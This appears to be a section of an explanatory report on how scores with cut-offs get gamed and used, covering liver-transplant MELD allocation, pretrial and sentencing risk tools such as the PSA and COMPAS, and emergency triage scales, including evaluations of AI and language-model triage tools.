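The new system ranked patients by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses three blood values to predict the risk of dying within three months. Being in intensive care and time spent waiting no longer counted towards a patient's rank. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, Snyder (2010) compared the year before the change with the year after. The share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker than before. Most livers stayed in the area where they were donated, and the fall was much larger in areas where several transplant centres competed for them.

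| | Recipients in intensive care, year before | Year after | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% | 12.7 |

A centre with no local competitors had less to gain from moving a patient up the list, because the next liver would probably go to one of its own patients anyway. Where centres competed, the average MELD score of recipients in intensive care rose from 26.0 to 31.3 after the reform, which suggests that many of those placed there before the reform had not been sick enough to need intensive care.

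However, Snyder found no sign that the gaming had diverted livers from the sickest patients. If it had, the average recipient should have become sicker after the reform by a larger amount in areas with more centres, and this did not happen. One explanation is that each centre moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the order of patients on the list hardly changed. The gaming still wasted intensive care, but a centre that refused to take part would have disadvantaged its own patients.

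We can't tell from the reform whether a continuous score is harder to game than a few classes, because the reform also changed the inputs. The old classes depended partly on subjective judgments, such as how much fluid had built up in a patient's abdomen, while the MELD score depends on blood tests. Once intensive care no longer counted, centres had no reason to fake it, which would have been true even if the new system had only three classes. Snyder also warns that the study doesn't prove competition causes gaming, since areas with several centres may differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

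### How people game a continuous score

Blood tests don't capture every danger, so American patients with certain conditions, such as liver cancer, can get extra points, called *exception points*. The medical blog gutsandgrowth summarises a study of 78,595 people who joined the transplant waiting list between 2005 and 2012. Patients with exceptions made up 27.3% of the list. Of those with liver cancer, 79.1% got a transplant and 4.5% died waiting, compared with 40.6% and 24.6% of patients without it.

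These figures show that a yes-or-no diagnosis had again become a way to move up the list, and Sandhu and Goldberg conclude that it gave liver cancer patients too much priority. The cancers were presumably real, so the figures don't show that doctors cheated. Liver cancer patients now have to wait six months for their extra points. In 2019, a national review board with standard criteria replaced the regional boards that had judged exceptions.

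People can also falsify the inputs. Germany adopted the MELD score in 2006, and in 2012 it emerged that doctors had been manipulating it. DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* reports that a commission examined all 24 of the country's liver transplant programmes and found serious violations in four, including false laboratory findings and false claims about dialysis. Prosecutors said 37 patients at the university clinic in Leipzig had been wrongly listed as needing dialysis, according to The Irish Times' *Doctors suspended over suspected falsified dialysis records*.

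A false claim of dialysis can raise a patient's score because the formula replaces measured creatinine, one of its three blood values, with a fixed, high value for anyone who has had at least two sessions in the past week. It does this because dialysis lowers creatinine and so makes a patient look healthier. The rule creates a cut-off within an otherwise continuous score. Hunold, Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver*, describe 30 later cases in Leipzig where staff had wrongly recorded qualifying dialysis, apparently by mistake. Correcting the entries lowered the median score from 33 to 22.5.

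Even when a continuous score is reported honestly, the rule that uses it can have cut-offs. Since 2020, American hospitals have offered most livers by bands of MELD scores. After the most urgent cases, livers go first to patients with a score of 37 or more within 500 nautical miles, then to those with 33 to 36. A patient with a score of 37 who is 500 nautical miles away therefore comes before a patient with 36 in the donor's own city. A doctor whose patient has a score of 36 has much the same incentive to change it as a Colombian official looking at a family with 48. Planners want to replace the bands with a single score that also counts factors such as distance, but as of July 2025 they had not settled what to include.

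### Secrecy

The Colombian case suggests that keeping a formula secret can work for a while, since the bunching at 47 appeared only after officials learned how to produce it. Hardt and colleagues don't think secrecy is a robust solution, because formulas leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Secrecy also gives an advantage to anyone with a contact inside the agency. It doesn't stop insiders, such as the New York teachers who marked exams and had a conversion chart that the students didn't have.

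A secret formula can also cause its designer to make errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a designer who hides a rule but expects people to respond as if they knew it. Even a small difference between the real rule and what people believe can make the designer's errors much larger. The school in the example raised its cut-off to 150 because it expected parents with 100 books to buy 50 more. If it keeps the rule secret, those parents don't know that books count and don't buy any, so the school rejects their children, who would have done well.

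People can't check a secret formula for mistakes or find out what they could legitimately do to improve their score. Secrecy may also be unlawful, as the German rulings against SCHUFA show.

### Checking the inputs

An agency that verifies the inputs can publish its formula. After the scandal, Leipzig's hospital had its laboratory check every MELD score before reporting it. Laboratory doctors compared each result with the patient's earlier tests and questioned claims about dialysis that didn't fit the blood values. Over six years, they checked 7,270 scores and found problems with 193, of which they corrected 48 and withheld 145. Hunold and colleagues identified no deliberate misreporting, which may mean that the checks deterred it. But the hospital was checking itself, and the laboratory couldn't always tell from blood tests whether a patient was taking drugs that slow clotting, which raise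 the score.

Central marking was even more effective in New York. When teachers from other schools began marking the exams in 2012, the inflation of scores near the cut-offs disappeared, along with the leniency that had helped some students graduate. An audit enforces the cut-off as written, so the agency needs an open way to make exceptions if a 64 is hardly different from a 65.

Audits are expensive and usually require someone to look through private records. An agency can save money by checking a random sample of cases near the cut-off, where cheating is most profitable. Suppose a false entry is worth 1,000 to whoever makes it, and anyone caught loses that amount and pays a fine of 4,000. Cheating then loses money on average once the chance of a check exceeds 20%. If 5% of all cases lie close to the cut-off, the agency can reach that level by checking about 1% of its cases. It can publish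 this policy, as long as nobody knows in advance which cases it will check.

Cheats who know the policy can aim for scores well past the cut-off, as the Colombian officials did when they gave 45,000 people a score of 31. The agency therefore needs some checks away from the cut-off too, and a search for duplicate answers would take little effort.

Checks also have to cover scores on both sides of the cut-off. New York required schools to re-mark maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64, supposedly for accuracy. Because nobody had to recheck a 65, teachers got a second chance to raise scores just below the cut-off but no equivalent chance to lower those just above it. When the state told schools in 2011 to stop re-marking these exams, manipulation fell by about 80%.

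In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho recommends that cities release detailed inspection data so that outsiders can examine how well the inspections work. This is the only remedy here that increases transparency, though cities have to protect the privacy of the people in the data.

### Gradual consequences

An agency can also remove the step, for example by changing a benefit gradually with the score instead of all at once at a cut-off. Suppose a benefit is worth 1,000 and a higher score means greater need. With a cut-off at 50, only people who score 50 or more get the 1,000. Under the gradual rule, the benefit rises evenly from nothing at 25 points to 1,000 at 75, so each point in that range is worth 20. The table shows who gains from gaming under each rule.

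| | Each extra point costs 50 | One false entry adds 10 points and costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 50 | People less than 20 points below the cut-off | People up to 10 points below the cut-off |
| Gradual benefit | Nobody | Nearly everyone between 25 and 75 |

Gradual consequences therefore work well when people have to pay for every point, as with the books. They can make gaming worse when a single lie adds many points, as with dialysis, because people who would have gained nothing from the lie under a cut-off now have a reason to tell it.

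Some things, such as a liver, can't be given in part, but an agency can still make the chance of getting one rise gradually with the score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that random noise in the measurements can do this. If the noise is large enough compared with the cost of gaming, nobody has a reason to game even a published cut-off. In the example above, if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, an extra point raises the chance of qualifying by at most 4 percentage points, which is worth 40, less than the 50 the point costs.

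Deliberately adding noise leads to wrong decisions, though. With this much noise, someone whose true score is 5 points above the cut-off has a 31% chance of not getting help. The agency can explain such a lottery, but it would have to tell some people that others with the same need got help and they did not.

Replacing a cut-off with a gradual scale also makes cheating harder to detect. A density test compares the number of cases just above and just below a cut-off, so it has nowhere to look if the benefit rises gradually. Colombia's records would still have contained 45,000 people with the same answers, but not the gap at 47 points.

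## How are recidivism tools built, and what have courts done with them?

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial. Defendants have little opportunity to game it because staff complete it from police and court records. Multnomah County, Oregon, switched to the PSA in June 2023. According to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), the county's previous tool required an interview, which limited how many assessments staff could finish for judges.

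### From nine factors to three outputs

Anyone can work out a PSA result by hand, although Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) forbids staff to do so to avoid mistakes. The table shows the points for each factor, from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). It has eleven rows because two of the nine factors also count in combination with others.

| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
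|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
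| Missed court in the past two years: once / more than once | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The first two totals are converted to scores from 1 to 6. For new arrests, a total of 0 becomes a score of 1, 1–2 becomes 2, 3–4 becomes 3, 5–6 becomes 4, 7–8 becomes 5, and 9 or more becomes 6. The developers merged neighbouring totals when they found no clear difference in outcomes between them. The violence points also have a six-step scale, but the report shows only whether the defendant has a violence flag, which is triggered by 4 or more points.

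A pending charge can change a defendant's results before anyone has proved it. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for assault while he is awaiting trial on another charge. He has one earlier conviction, for a minor non-violent offence that did not lead to jail, and he missed court once last year. He gets 4 points towards his missed-court score, 7 towards his new-arrest score and 4 towards the violent-arrest flag. The judge sees a missed-court score of 4, a new-arrest score of 5 and the flag. Without the pending charge, his points would be 3, 4 and 3. His missed-court score would still be 4, but his new-arrest score would drop to 3 and the flag would disappear.

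The seriousness of the current charge matters much less. A person with no record who is accused of a serious violent crime gets at most 3 violence points, too few to trigger the flag. APPR lets counties add their own rules for such charges but warns that too many exceptions would make decisions inconsistent.

Multnomah's matrix turns the two six-point scores into one of five levels of monitoring. At the lowest level, the person has no reporting duties. At the highest, the person phones in every week and may have to report in person once a month. Judges there use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor a person they have agreed to release.

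The matrix's usefulness depends on how well its conditions work. APPR's research summary cites two studies in which monitoring helped riskier people get to court, but no study with a practical finding that it reduces arrests. A high new-arrest score can therefore lead to monitoring that probably won't prevent a new arrest. Court-date reminders have better evidence behind them, and APPR's sample matrices give them to everyone, regardless of score.

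### What a top score means in different places

The PSA uses the same formula everywhere, but the same score can correspond to very different outcomes. The table combines Lovins and Magnuson's results with those in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) and New Jersey figures from *PSA Research* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research).

| Place | Outcome | New-arrest score of 1 | New-arrest score of 6 |
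|---|---|---|---|
| Multnomah County, Oregon | Jail booking for a new arrest | 7.5% | 32.4% |
| Two New Mexico districts | New arrest or charge | 8.0% | 40.4% |
| New Jersey | New charge | 9% | 53% |

A score of 1 means much the same in all three places, but a 6 corresponds to a rate of about one in three in Oregon and more than one in two in New Jersey. Some of the difference comes from what each place counted. The New Mexico figures also cover only felony cases, and the researchers left out four of six districts because the jail records were unreliable. APPR requires each report to show the nine factors and the three outputs, but its list doesn't include the local rate behind each score.

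The violence flag is a weaker predictor. In Multnomah, 10.1% of people with the flag had a new arrest for violence, compared with 5.8% of those without it. The figures were 12.7% and 4.7% in New Mexico, and 10.2% and 3.6% in Harris County, Texas. In all three places, roughly nine in ten people with the flag had no new arrest for violence.

The flag also misses most of the people it is meant to identify. Only 7% of the Multnomah sample were flagged, and the published figures imply that they made up about one in nine of those later arrested for violence. The flag's AUC was 0.524, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the problem may be reducing the scale to a yes-or-no flag. Validations in one county in Georgia and two in Washington State reported results for each step of the violence scale, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.66. The comparison is rough because those counties have different populations, but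 it fits the earlier finding that flagging a small minority loses most of the information in a score.

Multnomah's officials decided not to show judges the flag, and Lovins and Magnuson support that decision. The decision seems to conflict with APPR's rule that every report include all three outputs. New Mexico's researchers recommend keeping the PSA and giving decision makers more information about how uncertain its violence predictions are. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts were using the PSA.

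### COMPAS, Static-99R and VioGén

COMPAS, the commercial package that New York's probation departments used, takes in much more information than the PSA. It has about 137 questions, according to Huq (2019) in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*. The company doesn't publish the weights, so a defendant can't repeat the calculation as the 21-year-old's lawyer could. Judges in Wisconsin have seen the result as bar charts on a scale from 1 to 10, with the upper part marked "high". The charts don't show reoffending rates, which in New York ranged from 42.6% to 64.1% within the "high" category.

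The items and point values of Static-99R, the checklist for sexual offenders, are public, and its developers have changed its category names. The old "high" risk category covered men with 6 or more points, although the estimated five-year rate of sexual reoffending at 6 points is only 17.6%. Other tools used "high" for quite different levels of risk, so two tools could give the same man different labels.

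Hanson and colleagues therefore replaced the old names with five that compare a man with the average: "very low", "below average", "average", "above average" and "well above average". The names fit a common set of levels that American researchers had proposed for all such tools. The top level in that set is for people who are almost certain to reoffend, and Static-99R doesn't use it because no score identifies such men. "Well above average" avoids the judgment that "high" seems to imply about whether the risk is acceptable. But a juror who believes most sexual offenders reoffend will still take "well above average" to mean near-certainty. The court hears the 17.6% figure only if the evaluator or a lawyer brings it up.

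Spain's VioGén assesses the danger to a victim rather than assessing a defendant awaiting trial or sentence. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police complete a form of yes-or-no questions, and the software assigns a risk level. Until 2025 there were five levels, from "not detected" to "extreme". The level determines how the police protect her, with constant protection at the highest level. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, and they send the assessment to the judge who decides on a restraining order.

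In a 2022 audit, the Spanish organisation Eticas reported that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases. Since they can only raise the level, the software in effect sets a minimum level of protection, and a woman whose risk it underestimates depends on an officer to correct it. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that 55 of 98 women in a judicial review of killings had been at one of the two lowest levels. That doesn't prove that the ranking fails, because most women in the system were at those levels, so many killings could happen there even if each woman's risk was small. Interior Ministry figures in the same article show that about 8% of women at the lowest level, poorly named "not detected", and 14% at the next reported further harm. In January 2025, the ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which abolished the "not detected" level, so every case now starts at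 "low" or above.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those defendants did over the next two years. The journalists wanted to know how often the tool was wrong about Black and white defendants. A score from 1 to 10 isn't simply right or wrong, so they had to choose a cutoff. They treated 1 to 4 as a prediction that the person would not reoffend, and 5 to 10, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would.

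Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. According to Huq, the developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS was well calibrated because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. It also objected to where ProPublica had set the cutoff. ProPublica's published counts support both the disparity it reported and Northpointe's claim about calibration.

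| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False alarms, as a share of those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Misses, as a share of those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared the second and third rows, which group people by what they did and show how the tool had rated them. Northpointe's argument is closer to the last row, which groups people by rating and shows what they did. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the second row, while the last row is more useful to a judge, who sees the score before anyone knows the outcome.

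These rates depend on one another. If p is the base rate, V the positive predictive value (the last row) and C the share of reoffenders the tool catches, then

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × C.

Among 100 people, the tool correctly flags 100 × p × C. Each correct flag comes with (1 − V) / V false alarms, so there are 100 × p × C × (1 − V) / V false alarms in total. Dividing that total by the 100 × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false-alarm rate.

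If COMPAS's predictive value (V) had been 61% for both groups, and it had flagged 65% of reoffenders (C) in each, its false-alarm rate would still have been 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, because the groups' odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool can't have equal predictive values, false-alarm rates and miss rates all at once.

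The size of the gap depends on the cutoff. If ProPublica had counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, both false-alarm rates would have been lower, and a score of 5 would no longer have counted the same as a 10. The right cutoff depends on what a medium score led to in Broward's courtrooms, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

The conflict would still exist without a cutoff. Suppose a calibrated tool gives everyone a score of either 20% or 60%. In group A, half the people get each score, so the base rate is 40%. In group B, three-quarters get 60%, so the base rate is 50%. Among those who don't reoffend, the average score is 33% in group A and 44% in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score can't have both the same average for the two groups' reoffenders and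 the same average for their non-reoffenders.

A county could equalise the false-alarm rates by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. Calibration isn't a complete defence either, because the recorded outcome is usually an arrest or a charge, not a crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score can predict arrests accurately for both groups and still exaggerate the difference in behaviour between them.

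Huq thinks both sides chose the wrong test. He would judge a tool by the burden that the resulting detention and punishment place on a racial minority over time, including the harm to prisoners' children. Applying this test requires evidence about how judges use the scores.

### *State v. Loomis*

Two months after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's highest court ruled on the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee from the police. His sentencing report rated him high risk on all three COMPAS charts. The judge ruled out probation, partly because the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend", and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

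Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula and that using group statistics violated his right to an individualized sentence. The court upheld the sentence, mainly because the judge had other reasons for it and said it would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. They may use it to help assess whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, as long as it doesn't decide the matter. That distinction is hard to apply because a judge who concludes that someone can't live safely in the community will usually choose prison.

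The court also ordered that sentencing reports containing COMPAS scores carry written warnings. They have to explain that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret
- the scores describe groups, not individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating
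- the developers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not sentencing.

These are all reasons for doubt, but none of them helps a judge work out how much to adjust. A judge who reads them still doesn't know whether "high" means 20% or 60%, or whether the score is more likely to be too high or too low.

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases with known outcomes, along with the machine's predictions. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions, and did not make them better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Simpler wording made no real difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were. The warnings were written for judges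 at sentencing and might have more effect there, but those who rely on them have no comparable evidence that they work.

### Sentencing in Broward County and Virginia

Judges without tools are not very accurate or consistent. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study in which New Jersey judges predicted whether 960 defendants would reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and the outcomes was only about 0.2. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released nearly 25 percentage points more defendants than the strictest fifth. In one simulation, replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. But real courts give the algorithm's output to a judge, and the results have been much less impressive.

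*Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, examines sentencing in Broward County, the source of ProPublica's data. It compares more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county introduced COMPAS, using a causal model to adjust for differences between cases. People with low scores became much less likely to be sent to jail or prison than similar people had been before, and people with high scores became much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them grew because Black defendants tended to have higher scores.

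Fewer Black defendants were confined, but racial inequality in confinement increased, which makes the result hard to summarize with a single measure of fairness. The result depends on the model having accounted for everything else that changed. Every defendant in the later period faced a court that used COMPAS, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using two risk tools. One was meant to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison, and the other allowed longer sentences for high-risk sexual offenders. Defendants outside these two groups were unaffected. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first looked at people close to the cut-offs, who had nearly the same risk but got different recommendations.

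| Recommendation | Chance of jail or prison | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent: alternative to jail or prison | 6 points lower | About 23% shorter |
| Sexual offence: longer maximum sentence | 6 points higher | 34% longer |

So crossing a cut-off mattered, as it did for bail in Kentucky. But when judges were advised to avoid jail or prison, they followed that advice less than half the time.

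Stevenson and Doleac then compared the change among people eligible for the tools with the change among everyone else. For nonviolent offenders, the tool had no net effect on the chance of jail or prison or on the length of sentences. Shorter sentences for low-risk people offset longer ones for high-risk people. They found no robust sign that reoffending fell, which it should have done if the tool had helped judges lock up the right people. Judges also seemed to use the tool less over time.

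Age explains part of the disappointment. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The tool raised young defendants' chance of jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may accept the risk estimate but think that a 19-year-old is less to blame. Judges can weigh blame alongside a score, but a recommendation based on risk alone leaves it out.

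However, judges were more likely to use this freedom to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities statewide, though they couldn't rule out a moderate one. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool.

The tool for sexual offenders was meant to lengthen sentences and could only recommend harsher ones, but it shortened them on average because judges were more lenient with men who had low scores. It gave judges a ranking without any rate of reoffending, so it's not obvious why they would have concluded that these men were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if the man reoffended, and many of the judges they interviewed mentioned the risk of blame. Albright suggests a similar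 explanation for the effect of Kentucky's recommendations.

### Do judges improve on the tool?

Overriding a tool is useful only if the judge has information that the tool lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges get a risk assessment and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so leniency toward young defendants should not explain their overrides.

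A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both judge risk equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had been jailed, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

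Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The tenth who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants whose files looked similar, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information outside the file.

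In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Both groups had similar override rates, so an agency would have to check how the overrides turned out to identify the better judges.

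The strongest design is a randomised trial, and researchers have run one of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying anything. The county's own formula turns the PSA's outputs and other information into a recommendation for one or the other. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge received the PSA. The first analysis found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used slightly updated interim data to test whether the decisions became more accurate.

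They faced the same difficulty as Angelova and colleagues, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomising which hearings use the PSA makes it possible to compare errors anyway. Suppose that in 100 hearings without the PSA, the judge grants 70 signature bonds, and 15 of those people are arrested again while 55 are not. In 100 hearings with it, the judge grants 72, and 16 are arrested again while 56 are not. The judge has therefore given a signature bond to one more person who is arrested again. But both sets of hearings should contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, so if one more of them got it, one fewer faced needless cash bail. The total number of errors is unchanged, although the total itself is unknown.

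The real result was similar. Seeing the PSA made the judge agree with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often but did not change the error rate. With or without it, the judge departed from the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because more people who would not have reoffended would have faced cash bail.

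This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, but the two studies asked different questions, as well as covering different places and tools. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off until it released as many people as the judge did, to compare how well each ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated Dane County's recommendations as issued, with a cut-off stricter than the judge's. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still give worse advice if its cut-off is in the wrong place. Dane County could test whether this is its problem by keeping the PSA's scores and recommending cash bail only as often as its judge already imposes it.

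## How are medical and welfare triage tools built, and what happened when staff used them?

An emergency department nurse has a few minutes to decide who can wait. This sorting by urgency, called *triage*, nearly always uses categories because the hospital has only a few possible responses: treat the patient at once, find a bed soon, or send the patient to the waiting room or a fast-track clinic. Staff lose nothing by grouping patients with slightly different risks if the response would be the same. Categories also let staff communicate quickly. In the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook*, a nurse tells a colleague, "I need a bed for a level-1 patient", and the colleague knows that the patient is unstable without hearing the history.

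### The Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) has five levels, and according to the handbook, 94% of American emergency departments use it. The nurse works through questions in order and stops at the first one that settles the level, without calculating a score.

| Level | What puts a patient there |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention |
| 2 | High-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress |
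| 3 | Stable, but will probably need several kinds of resource |
| 4 | Stable, and will probably need one |
| 5 | Stable, and will probably need none |

Blood tests count as one resource however many the doctor orders, and tablets don't count at all. A final check of vital signs can move a patient to a more urgent level. For an adult, a heart rate above 100 or an oxygen level below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the patient's level.

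ESI therefore ranks patients by danger at the top levels and by workload at the lower ones. A level-3 patient isn't necessarily sicker than a level-4 patient, but will keep the staff busier. The Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales tie each level to a maximum wait for a doctor. ESI sets no times, so each hospital decides how to act on each level. In practice, patients at the top levels see a doctor within minutes, according to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023).

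In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared nurses' urgency ratings with what patients turned out to need in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals. Nurses rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they were (*under-triage*) and 28.9% as more urgent (*over-triage*).

The 3.3% figure is low partly because few emergency department patients are critically ill. The nurses' triage levels identified only 66% of those who were. This standard is harsh because it uses facts that nobody had when the patient arrived, but that doesn't explain why under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals that used the same scale.

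Nurses in these departments put 61% of patients in level 3 and fewer than 2% in levels 1 and 5 combined. If urgency were normally distributed, five levels used in those proportions would keep about 80% of the information in a continuous measure, about the same as three levels with well-chosen cutoffs.

### Software that recommends a level

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that is meant to move patients out of the middle triage level. The software uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes: death in hospital or a need for intensive care, a need for emergency surgery, and hospital admission. If either of the first two probabilities exceeds a cut-off, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability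 of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation and may choose a different one.

After three emergency departments adopted the tool, the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, or by about 16 once the researchers adjusted for other changes. The departments handled 9.6% more visits, and revenue rose by $15.4 million.

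These are before-and-after comparisons, and some of the researchers work for the corporate group that makes the tool. Shorter stays also don't show that the extra patients on the fast track were safe there. The most important figure to check is the under-triage rate, because a hospital that earns more by moving patients through quickly has a reason to prefer a tool that rates more of them low-acuity.

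Whether AI triage is more accurate than nurses depends on the tool. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used the Emergency Severity Index levels that physicians assigned to children as the standard. Nurses matched them in 53.1% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. The paper also cites results for KATE, a purpose-built triage system, which was right in 75.7% of cases, compared with 59.8% for nurses.

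A triage tool's agreement with a reference level can hide its most dangerous errors. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a language-model triage tool on 10,030 emergency cases, one with only a prompt and one that also had triage rules to follow.

| | Prompt only | Prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Level not urgent enough | 13.1% | 29.8% |
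| Level too urgent | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level-1 patients given a less urgent level | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Repeat runs that gave the case's most common level | 85% | 100% |

The last row comes from a smaller test, in which the researchers ran each of 40 cases 20 times. The version with rules was perfectly consistent in that test, but it was wrong more often than right on the large set. Consistency, a common argument for using categories, therefore does not ensure accuracy.

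The version with rules also made larger errors with level-1 patients, putting 45.1% of them in level 3 or a less urgent level. When the version without rules under-triaged a level-1 patient, it nearly always chose level 2, which still gets the patient seen quickly.

Members of the public now ask chatbots how urgently they need care before they leave home. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, on 60 written scenarios in 16 versions each. In more than half of the emergencies, the assistant recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In one asthma case, it noted early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

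In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examine how much of this failure comes from the model and how much from the answer format. They note that the headline figure of 51.6% comes from only four scenarios, the ones where "emergency department now" was the sole acceptable answer. The original test also made the assistant choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of each scenario to six other models in several formats.

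| Question and answer format | Under-triage in the four emergencies |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer by letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, answer in prose | 50% |

In every one of the prose failures, the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the judges scored the advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which makes prose look by far the worst format. Many of the prose answers also told the patient to check something and go to hospital if it was bad, which a single letter can't express. Prose did better in a separate asthma case, where three models chose the right letter in 0% to 24% of runs but recommended emergency care every time they could answer freely.

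So neither format is reliably better here, and an under-triage rate means little unless readers know the scale used to measure it. The same problem affects older tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, but the 2% figure came from a study that counted only cases with potential for harm.

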